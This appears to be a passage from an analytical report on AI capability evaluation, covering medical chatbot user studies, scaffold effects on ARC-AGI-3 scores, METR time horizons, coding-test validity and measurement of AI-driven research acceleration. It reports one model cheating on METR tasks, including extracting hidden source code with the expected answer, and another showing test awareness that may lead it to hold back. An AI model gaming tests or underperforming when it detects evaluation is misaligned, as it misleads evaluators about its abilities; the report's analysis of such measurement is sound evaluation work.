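The success rate fell at two points in the conversations. When users described the scenario in their own words, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average, down from 95% when the models had the full text. Then at least half of the users who had been offered a relevant condition left it out of their answer. This second drop was larger and brought the success rate below 34.5%.

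To understand the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Some gave too much weight to an incidental detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia, and one recommended the Australian emergency number. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

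As for the second loss, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Users listed 1.33 conditions in their answers, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they were barely better at choosing relevant suggestions than if they had picked at random. Part of this loss comes from the scoring, which counted an answer as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, giving shorter lists fewer chances to succeed. But the researchers had asked users for all relevant conditions, and a real patient also has to decide which suggestion to act on.

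*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) came close to testing whether people do better when someone else writes the prompt. In the study, 600 people in Germany read a description of a real patient's symptoms and decided how urgent the case was. They then saw either ChatGPT's answer to a ready-made prompt containing the full description or the result from Ada, a symptom-checking app, and could change their decision. With ChatGPT, their accuracy was 54.8% before and 54.2% after. With Ada, it rose from 53.2% to 64.5%, not far below the app's own score of 19 out of 27 cases (70%).

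So people can benefit from a machine's advice, and users were probably not solely to blame for the failure with ChatGPT. Most of those who changed their minds after reading its answer chose more urgent care, and the share who correctly recognized that a patient could manage at home fell from 16.3% to 8.1%. In separate interviews, some participants complained that ChatGPT gave generic advice without indicating how likely each diagnosis was, whereas they liked Ada's figures, such as "4 out of 100 people".

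### Why a person can do worse than the model

People can do worse with a model than the model does alone because they don't have to copy its answer, even when that is their best strategy. A participant who pasted in the whole scenario and copied out the reply would have matched the model's 94.9% on average.

Let a be the share of conversations in which the model gives a right answer, k the share of those right answers that the user keeps, and w the share of the remaining cases in which the user gets it right anyway. Then:

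user's accuracy = a × k + (1 − a) × w

Someone who copies every answer keeps all the right ones (k = 1) and corrects none of the wrong ones (w = 0), so they score the same as the model. Someone who uses their own judgment gains by correcting the model's errors and loses by rejecting its right answers. When the model is very good, there are few errors to correct. If it is right in 950 cases out of 1,000, a user who rejects one right answer in ten loses 95 cases and can gain back at most 50 by correcting every error. In the British study, the model's accuracy (a) had also fallen, to about 0.69, because users described the scenario incompletely. Those users kept at most half of the model's right answers (k = 0.5), and fewer if they corrected any of its errors.

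It can be reasonable for users to reject the advice. They don't know the model's success rate, they see several suggestions at once, and any obvious mistake gives them a reason for doubt. If they copied everything, they would also copy the model's mistakes. *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, a randomized pilot trial, found that teams with a model often deferred to it and made decisions no faster or more accurately than teams without one. In three of the trial's 18 scenarios, every team with a model chose a wrong answer.

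Medical training does not remove the problem. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes three randomized trials in which doctors worked with AI. In the first, GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnoses, although it did well alone. In the other two, one on managing patients and one on diagnosis, AI helped the doctors, but they still did not reliably beat the AI working alone.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

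Bean and colleagues checked two ways of predicting these failures that would be cheaper for developers than recruiting a thousand people. The first used the models' scores on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually reached the pass mark of about 60%, but their scores on a topic only weakly predicted how well their users did on the matching scenario. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. Some topics had very few questions (tinnitus had six), so a weak relationship is partly to be expected.

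The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model instructed to play a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well below the 94.9% the models achieved on their own, and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time. They still did much better than the real participants.

The simulated patients' scores were also poor predictors of which scenarios people would find difficult. If the simulation were perfect and simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, we would expect real people to do the same, giving a regression slope of 1. For the level of care, the slopes for the three models were between 0.20 and 0.33. For conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, none distinguishable from zero. Real people also varied much more than the simulated patients, who chose the right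 level of care either every time or never in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario.

### Newer models

All three models were old by 2026. CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a republished New York Times report, quotes OpenAI's response that its current models are significantly better at health questions and, according to internal data, make far fewer of the common mistakes. That may well be true, but the older models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time, so a better model could add at most five percentage points to that figure unless it also changed what happened in the conversation. There is more room for improvement on the level of care.

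A model can get more information from users by asking better questions. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google study of 13,917 Fitbit users who discussed their own symptoms with a system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of five versions. One let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do, and the other four drew out more information with follow-up questions or a minimum number of exchanges. Among participants who reported a diagnosis from a clinician, accuracy was on average about 28% higher with those four versions than with the user-led one. The versions that used questions from standard medical interviews included the right diagnosis in their top five suggestions 77.5% of the time.

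This is good evidence that much of the first loss is avoidable, and it comes from people with real symptoms. It doesn't measure the second loss, because Breda and colleagues scored the system's list of diagnoses and not what the participants concluded from it. Models also don't always ask good questions. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), models and resident physicians questioned the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. The models reached the right diagnosis in 27% of cases. The physicians did so in 48%, and they needed 40% fewer exchanges. The harder cases may account for much of the difference from the Google study, and the patient was again a simulation.

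Other recent work leaves out the user's decision or measures something else. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tests OpenAI's health product on 60 written cases, with no human users. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), which Google offered to 5,960 adults, found that people felt better prepared for a doctor's appointment after using a specialized assistant, but people can feel prepared and still be wrong. A trial registration reproduced by Syfrah describes a study much closer to the British one. In the registered study, members of the public answer medical questions before and after using DeepSeek's V3 or R1 model, but no results appear to be public. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have repeated the British study with current models and scored the users' own answers.

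### From patients to attackers

People scored below the model alone in the British study, and doctors did not reliably beat it. Many attackers would therefore probably fail to use some of a model's ability too. It is less safe to assume that they would gain nothing from it, because the British study used common medical conditions and its control group could draw on everyday experience and a good public website. Bean and colleagues suggest that the results might differ for rarer conditions.

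*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 students, provides some support for this. Students with a model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, and those without one did so 32.4% of the time. For one rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model got it right and none of the others did. An attacker attempting something unfamiliar may be more like these students than like someone with a headache. But the laboratory trial in virology suggests that a model doesn't always help people with unfamiliar tasks.

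A motivated attacker would also try harder than a volunteer who receives £2.25 to consider somebody else's illness. He could paste in whole documents, put the same question to several models and come back the next day with a better question. This should recover some of the information that hurried users left out. Extra effort would help less where the user does not know which details matter. Unlike a patient, an attacker who hides his purpose to avoid a refusal may have to leave out context that the model needs to give good advice.

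Choosing among the model's suggestions would be easier for an attacker who can test them. The British participants never found out whether they were right, whereas someone writing software can run it and see what happens. Someone growing cells may wait days for a result and then not know what went wrong. Choosing correctly should therefore be easier in tasks with quick, clear feedback than in laboratory work, although none of these medical studies tested that directly.

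## One model, several scores: how scaffolds and scoring rules change a result

In the British medical study, adding a person to the test lowered the score. Scores can change just as much when no person takes part. In September 2026 ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs puzzle benchmarks for AI, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same benchmark, 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another. In June METR had published three estimates for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 because METR changed only the scoring rule.

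### Two scaffolds for the same games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the model has to explore to find out how each game works and what counts as winning. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with a typical human player. A level that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline earns a quarter of the credit, so 62.7% is not the share of games the model won. The games are harmless, but they show the effect of a scaffold unusually clearly.

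A game can last hundreds of moves, and a model has only the information that the scaffold sends with each request. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. The Standard harness is a minimal interface that works the same way for every company's models and lets the model carry forward whatever notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it also preserves the model's private reasoning before each move and condenses long conversations so that they still fit (compaction).

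| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures come from different effort settings. At maximum effort the gap is 36 points, and at high effort it is 45. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the small differences within the right-hand column mean little. But the gap is at least 35 points at every setting, which is too large and consistent to be luck. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

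OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained much of the problem through tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later supported the same conclusion.

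ARC Prize treats the Standard figure as the like-for-like comparison because every model gets the same interface. It also believes a future system with human-level general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. OpenAI objects that it trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning and runs them that way in its products, so a test that removes this reasoning is a poor guide to how the models perform in real use. Both points are fair, since the conditions are identical for all models but may hurt some more than others.

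The 62.7% figure is therefore the right one for comparing Astra with other companies' models or with its predecessor, Sol, which scored 7.8% on the standard scaffold. Many reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which credits the new model with a gain that came partly from the scaffold. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own launch coverage did this. The 99.9% figure is a better guide to what a customer could do using Astra with OpenAI's software.

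Neither figure measures how well Astra plays when it can write programs. ARC Prize tested this with a third scaffold, PRO-LONG, in which Astra built maze solvers and other tools for individual games. Since the human players had no such tools, ARC Prize regards these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

### One set of runs, three time horizons

METR's measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model would succeed half the time. It measures the difficulty of the task, and the model itself may finish much faster or slower than the human. METR runs the model on software tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve has this form:

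P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

P(t) is the probability of success on a task that takes a human t hours, h is the time horizon, and b controls how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

The scoring rule mattered for Sol because the model cheated often. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested on the same scaffold. METR reported Sol's time horizon under three ways of scoring these attempts.

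| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work, while 11.3 hours is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Every row uses the same system and the same runs. Only the definition of success changes, so the rows do not contradict each other.

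The estimates are so far apart because the suite has few very long tasks, so a high success rate on them pushes the horizon well beyond the range that METR tested. Suppose that b is 1 and that a group of 16-hour tasks alone determines the curve. The horizon is then 16 hours multiplied by the odds of success. With invented success rates of 40% and 95%, it would be:

16 × 0.40 / 0.60 ≈ 10.7 hours

16 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 304 hours

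The success rate has slightly more than doubled, but the horizon is 28 times as long. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with this task set. It has since updated its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

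Even within the tested range, equal proportional increases in time horizon can represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

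METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure is a sensible way to measure what Sol does within the rules, but it may understate the model's ability, because a model that steals the answer might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how often Sol gets a passing grade by any means. That matters to someone who worries about AI systems getting around restrictions, but finding the answer to a long task does not show that a model could do the work. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

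METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still judged that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI. That judgment is reasonable, but the trend is weak evidence against a sudden jump, which is one thing such a test should detect. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

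### What one score says about the best scaffold

METR believes that the prompts in a scaffold can affect how often a model cheats, so a new scaffold might change the time horizon even if the model's ability stays the same. More often, people change scaffolds to improve a model's performance. In February 2026 the research group Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix real software problems. Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that key models performed significantly better when retested. It had also changed the test environments and the limits on how much text a model could use, so the scaffold may account for only part of the gain.

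Such results suggest that a single score should count as a minimum. Let s(x) be the model's average success rate on a fixed set of tasks with scaffold x. By definition, the best scaffold does at least as well as any other:

s(best) ≥ s(x)

A score under one scaffold is therefore a lower bound, within sampling error, on what the model can do under the best one. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games, but changing two settings later nearly tripled that score. So a high score is stronger evidence that a model has an ability than a low score is that the model lacks it.

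We can't tell from the bound how much better the best scaffold would be. Sometimes the difference is small. METR (2026) compared its own simple scaffolds with two that AI companies had built for programming, Claude Code and Codex. Opus 4.5 did about equally well with Claude Code and with one of METR's scaffolds. GPT-5 did no better with Codex than with another METR scaffold. One possible reason is that people usually supervise Claude Code and Codex as they work, while METR's tasks have no user. GPT-5 sometimes ended its work in Codex by offering further help, as if a user were present.

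In other cases the scaffold makes a large difference. *CORE-Bench* tests whether AI agents can reproduce scientific results, and the benchmark's team first ran Opus 4.5 with their own scaffold. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes how Nicholas Carlini told them that the model did drastically better with a scaffold based on Claude Code. The best scaffold can also improve while the model stays the same. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) found clear benefits on ARC-AGI-3 from letting a system revise parts of its own scaffold, such as its memory and tools.

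When testers try many scaffolds and report only the highest score, sampling error can make them overstate the model's success rate. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 50% with each of ten scaffolds, and the testers run each one on 100 tasks. The standard error of each score is five points, so the best of ten independent scores would average about 58%, with the extra eight points due to luck. METR reduces this problem by choosing a scaffold on a small set of tasks and then measuring the model on a separate, larger set.

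The lower-bound argument also requires each recorded success to be real. If answers leak, a model can score well by remembering a solution or looking it up. To prevent lookups, Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes the later history of each software project, which contains the human fix. A scaffold can leak answers too. If its programmer stored the winning moves for every game, even a weak model could get a perfect score. Cheating also produces false successes, so Sol's 270 hours is not a lower bound on its ability to do long tasks.

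A grader that accepts wrong answers can push a score above the model's real ability. If a grader rejects right answers, as auditors have also found in coding tests, the score is too low but still a valid lower bound. The score is also a lower bound if a model holds back because it recognizes a test. OpenAI found more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra's scores could still serve as lower bounds, but its real ability might be further above them.

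### Which scaffold a regulator should use

A regulator could test every model with the same scaffold, which would treat developers alike and let it track progress over time. ARC Prize argues that companies' self-reported scores can't be compared fairly because their prompts and datasets differ. Small changes can matter. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) treats a game with a new description or without its images as a different test environment, and keeps these details fixed when comparing agents. If the regulator instead chose a scaffold for each model, searching harder for one company's model than for another's would make the first look more dangerous.

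However, a standard scaffold can badly understate what some models can do. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% with ARC Prize's standard scaffold, less than half of Astra's score. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for AI agents, says Opus 5 reached 99.95% with its scaffold. This is a vendor's unverified claim, and the tasks may differ, since ARC Prize keeps the games for its official scores private. If the claim is even roughly right, anyone could have closed most of the apparent gap between the two models with free software.

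The alternative is to test each model with the strongest scaffold that an adversary could build. This fits the threat better, because an attacker has no reason to use the regulator's scaffold, and people will keep finding better ones once a model is public, as Carlini did. But testers can't know whether they have found the strongest scaffold, and the result depends on their skill and how long they search. They may also need help from the developer, who knows the model best. When METR assessed an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied partly on OpenAI's statements about how to draw out the model's abilities. A developer has less reason to help if a high score would bring new restrictions.

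OpenAI's proposal to test models with the settings used in its products falls between these options. Such tests would show what a model can do for ordinary customers, though a capable attacker might build a better setup.

For a capability threshold, the lower-bound argument favors using both kinds of test. If a model passes the threshold with the common scaffold, and the successes are genuine, the regulator does not need to look for a better one. If it falls short, the regulator still has to check whether it would pass with a stronger scaffold. That search needs a fixed budget, or a developer could never show that its model was below the threshold. The budget should depend on the adversary. A month of work by two engineers might be a fair stand-in for the effort of a small criminal group, but it would be a poor guide to what a state's hacking unit could build.

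## Software and AI research: passing tests, usable work and the pace of progress

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude models write more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. The company's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that internal measures show no sustained AI-driven doubling in the pace of development. People could cite the first finding as proof that AI can do software and research work, and the second as proof that it can't yet do much of it.

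Writing code is several steps away from speeding up a whole company, and AI can do well at one step and badly at the next. Code can pass its tests and still be unusable. Usable code may not save anyone time, and saving time on one task may barely shorten the whole project.

### Code that passes and code that people accept

A coding benchmark usually scores a model's work by running tests, short programs that check whether the code behaves correctly. Maintainers of real projects also want readable code, documentation, and new tests to catch later mistakes.

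METR's *Research Update* from August 2025 compared whether AI-written code passes tests with whether it is usable. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken human developers an average of 1.3 hours each. The model's code passed the human developers' tests in 38% of attempts, give or take 19 points. METR staff then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that none could be added to the project without changes.

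The 38% and the zero are easy to misread together because 11 of those 15 attempts had also failed the tests, so the finding about code that passes rests on four attempts. If half of all passing code were good enough to use, four unusable attempts in a row would still happen about one time in 16. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't do what the task asked. Even so, the model had done much of the work. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one, about a third of the time a human takes for a whole task.

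In March 2026 METR published a larger study whose reviewers were maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. They came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

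Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and they approved only 68% of these. METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68 to correct for this, which turns a raw rate of 34% into 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

This is much better evidence than the four attempts from 2025, but it doesn't show a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one try, while a human developer usually gets comments and revises. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. It also found that approval rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. But the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, well within sampling error, when the comparison includes only the leading model at each date.

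### Faulty tests and construct mismatches

When a maintainer rejects code that passed a test, the test may be faulty, or it may be a sound test of something narrower than what the maintainer wants. METR's reviewers gave reasons of both kinds for their decisions. Some changes didn't solve the problem or broke other parts of the program, which a better test could have caught. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. This second kind of rejection reflects a construct mismatch, which a more thorough check of whether the code works would not remove.

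OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, deals almost entirely with faulty tests. It audits SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. OpenAI's researchers, working with AI agents, judged 200 of those broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and this review found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken overall, and it has withdrawn its recommendation.

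Some of the faults lower scores because the tests require details that are missing from the instructions, or because the instructions leave out a requirement or point the model toward the wrong behavior. Others raise scores because the tests check too little of what the task requires.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%, or 587 tasks. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks were sound, so at least 105 of those passes were on broken tasks. Weak tests can't explain all of these passes, because they were the engineers' most common diagnosis for only about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark). In the remaining cases, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or seen the solution in training.

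An adjudicator should treat a faulty test differently from a construct mismatch. If a test is faulty, nobody should rely on its score for anything, and she can ask for a corrected one. If the test works but measures something other than what she needs to know, the score is still valid for what it measures. A repaired SWE-bench Pro would be a good measure of whether a model can write working code, but she would still need other evidence to know whether anyone would use that code.

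### Developers' time

Explaining a task to a model, waiting for the result and checking it can take longer than doing the work by hand. METR tested this with experienced open-source developers, who listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. For each task, METR randomly allowed or forbade the use of AI. METR (2026) gives the results of the first trial, from early 2025, and of a second that began in August 2025.

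| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 developers from the first | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The slowdown in the first trial surprised METR. Leading models could already fix 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour. But a developer may still have to spend half an hour cleaning up code that passes its tests, so a model can score well on tests and still slow developers down.

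The second trial seems to show that AI had begun to help, but METR considers the data unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part for that reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI.

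Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take an hour each with or without AI, and the other two each take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. AI would cut the total from 48 hours to 12. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the researchers will find no benefit. The example is invented, but one participant described avoiding tasks that take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

Some developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an agent ran. METR believes that the second trial probably understates the benefit of AI, and that developers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

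The first trial and its follow-up don't contradict each other, though the 37-point gap between the results for the original developers is somewhat larger than sampling error would usually produce. The tools had improved by the time of the second trial, and the developers were choosing tasks differently. The first result remains good evidence about early 2025, but quoting it as a finding about current models would be a mistake.

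### Research tasks

Most of the evidence on AI research comes from AI companies. The figures below, which Anthropic published in June 2026 about its own models and staff, are all self-reported.

| Figure | What it measures | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| About 52 times | How much faster a small model's training code ran after Claude Mythos Preview had rewritten it | Depends on how slow the original code was |
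| Over 80% | Share of merged code that Claude wrote, May 2026 | Counts lines of code, whatever their value |
| 8 times | Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of productivity |
| About 4 times | How much more staff thought they produced with Mythos Preview than with no AI; median of 130 answers | Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower |
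| 76% | Success rate of coding sessions on the most open-ended tasks | A Claude model judged success |
| 97% | Share of a performance gap that agents closed in a safety experiment; two researchers closed 23% in a week | People chose the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models |

The 52-fold figure is the easiest to misuse because it measures how much faster a program ran, not how much faster Claude worked than a researcher. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the same code four times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading the figure as a real-world training speed-up and considers the trend more informative. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52 times less than a year later. This increase is strong evidence of progress on a task with a fixed goal and an automatic check.

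Choosing what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. For 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The 64% figure is useful for comparing models, as Anthropic does, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than the researchers, because it covers only moments when they had chosen badly.

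### Why a fast task can leave a slow project

A large speed-up on one part of the work can have little effect on the whole. Let p be the share of a project's time that the part used to take, and let s be how many times faster it has become. Then:

speed-up of the whole project = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Imagine a project of 100 days, of which 10 go on programming and 90 on choosing experiments, waiting for computers to run them and interpreting the results. Suppose that AI makes the programming 52 times as fast (a generous use of Anthropic's figure). The 10 days shrink to about 0.2, and the project now takes 90.2 days:

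100 / 90.2 ≈ 1.11

If programming takes 10 of a project's 100 days, making it 52 times as fast makes the whole project only 11% faster. If programming takes 50 of the 100 days, the same speed-up makes the project 1.96 times as fast, and even instant programming would only double its pace. To double a project's pace, a 52-fold speed-up has to cover at least 51% of the original time, and a fourfold speed-up at least 67%.

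Anthropic makes the same point about its own work, where human review became a new bottleneck as engineers produced more code. The share of code that Claude writes can't be used as p, because the remaining lines may take most of the thought and much of research isn't programming.

The formula assumes that people carry on with the same project, but in practice they change what they do. When programming takes less effort, researchers can run experiments they would once have skipped, and one of these may turn out to be very important. The extra work may also be worth less than it appears. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's systems, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. The fixes cut one class of errors a thousandfold, but Anthropic gives them as an example of work that would not otherwise have been done, so they did not save the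 company four years.

### The pace of progress

Anthropic's September statement about Claude Opus 5.5 concerns the company's overall pace. Anthropic also says that the model is far from able to replace its researchers and engineers, and that outside testing was consistent with its conclusions. METR, which did some of that testing, says it had ten working days of access, used five tasks, and did not set out to verify whether Anthropic was complying with any threshold (METR, 2026). Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

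METR then examined the question with far better access. From mid-August to late October, it studied Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this.

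News reports summarized the finding as a doubling of Anthropic's pace, which sounds like a flat contradiction of the September system card. But the card's claim was about acceleration due to AI, and METR's 1.9 is the total. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. If that means 80% of the increase above the old pace, then AI alone would have raised the pace to:

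1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72 times

That is less than a doubling, so both statements could be true. But the same calculation with the ends of METR's interval gives a range of 1.4 to 2.4, so the evidence doesn't rule out a doubling due to AI. The two assessments also used different data. Anthropic's system card for another model, Haiku 5.5, had put the total at 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models.

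In informal polls, employees with access to the best internal model gave far higher estimates, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight, because people had answered quickly and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree. Even if the answers were right, a 12-fold speed-up on 46% of the work would make the work as a whole only about 1.7 times as fast.

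METR's estimate also has weaknesses. The index behind it, Anthropic's version of a public one, covers tasks that are easy to check. If usable work improves more slowly than test scores, as METR's maintainer study tentatively suggested, then the index exaggerates the real acceleration. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look faster.

Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who defended the cuts by arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster. That is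 a reasonable concern, but the cuts leave the public relying on METR's judgment. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

These distinctions do not resolve the whole dispute. In July 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR, after reading the November findings, thought the company had apparently already crossed the threshold.

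In a system card published on 9 November, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the statement to investors is about where the company's research is heading.

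### What a treaty on automated research would need

If states agree to limit automated AI research because they fear that AI will improve faster than anyone can manage, they need to measure how much AI has increased the pace of AI progress. Test scores, the share of code that AI writes and the time developers save can all rise substantially without showing how much faster progress has become. The measurement has to cover an AI company's work as a whole, including its unreleased models, since those may be doing the research.

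The hardest part is establishing a baseline. Nobody can observe Anthropic in 2026 without AI, so METR had to compare the company with its own past and then judge how much of the difference AI had caused. An adjudicator would face the same problem and would need evidence that Anthropic has kept from the public. If each company supplied only its own estimate, she couldn't tell whether a low estimate reflected slow progress or a cautious choice of data.

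Measuring pace also gives a late warning. After a year of faster progress, METR's interval for the speedup still ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so a treaty that required proof that the pace had doubled might be triggered well after the doubling happened. For an earlier warning, states could add a second trigger based on research tasks, such as agents completing several new studies that independent experts accept. Expert judgment would work better here than a coding benchmark, because an automatic check would probably not detect that a technically competent study had failed to answer its question.

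Some states might object to research without human control at any speed. They would need records of who chose the experiments, who ran them and who checked the results. Measuring the pace of research would not be enough, because a company could remove human control while its overall pace stayed the same, or double its pace with people still making every important decision.

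## Cyberattack: tests without safeguards, released products and reports of misuse

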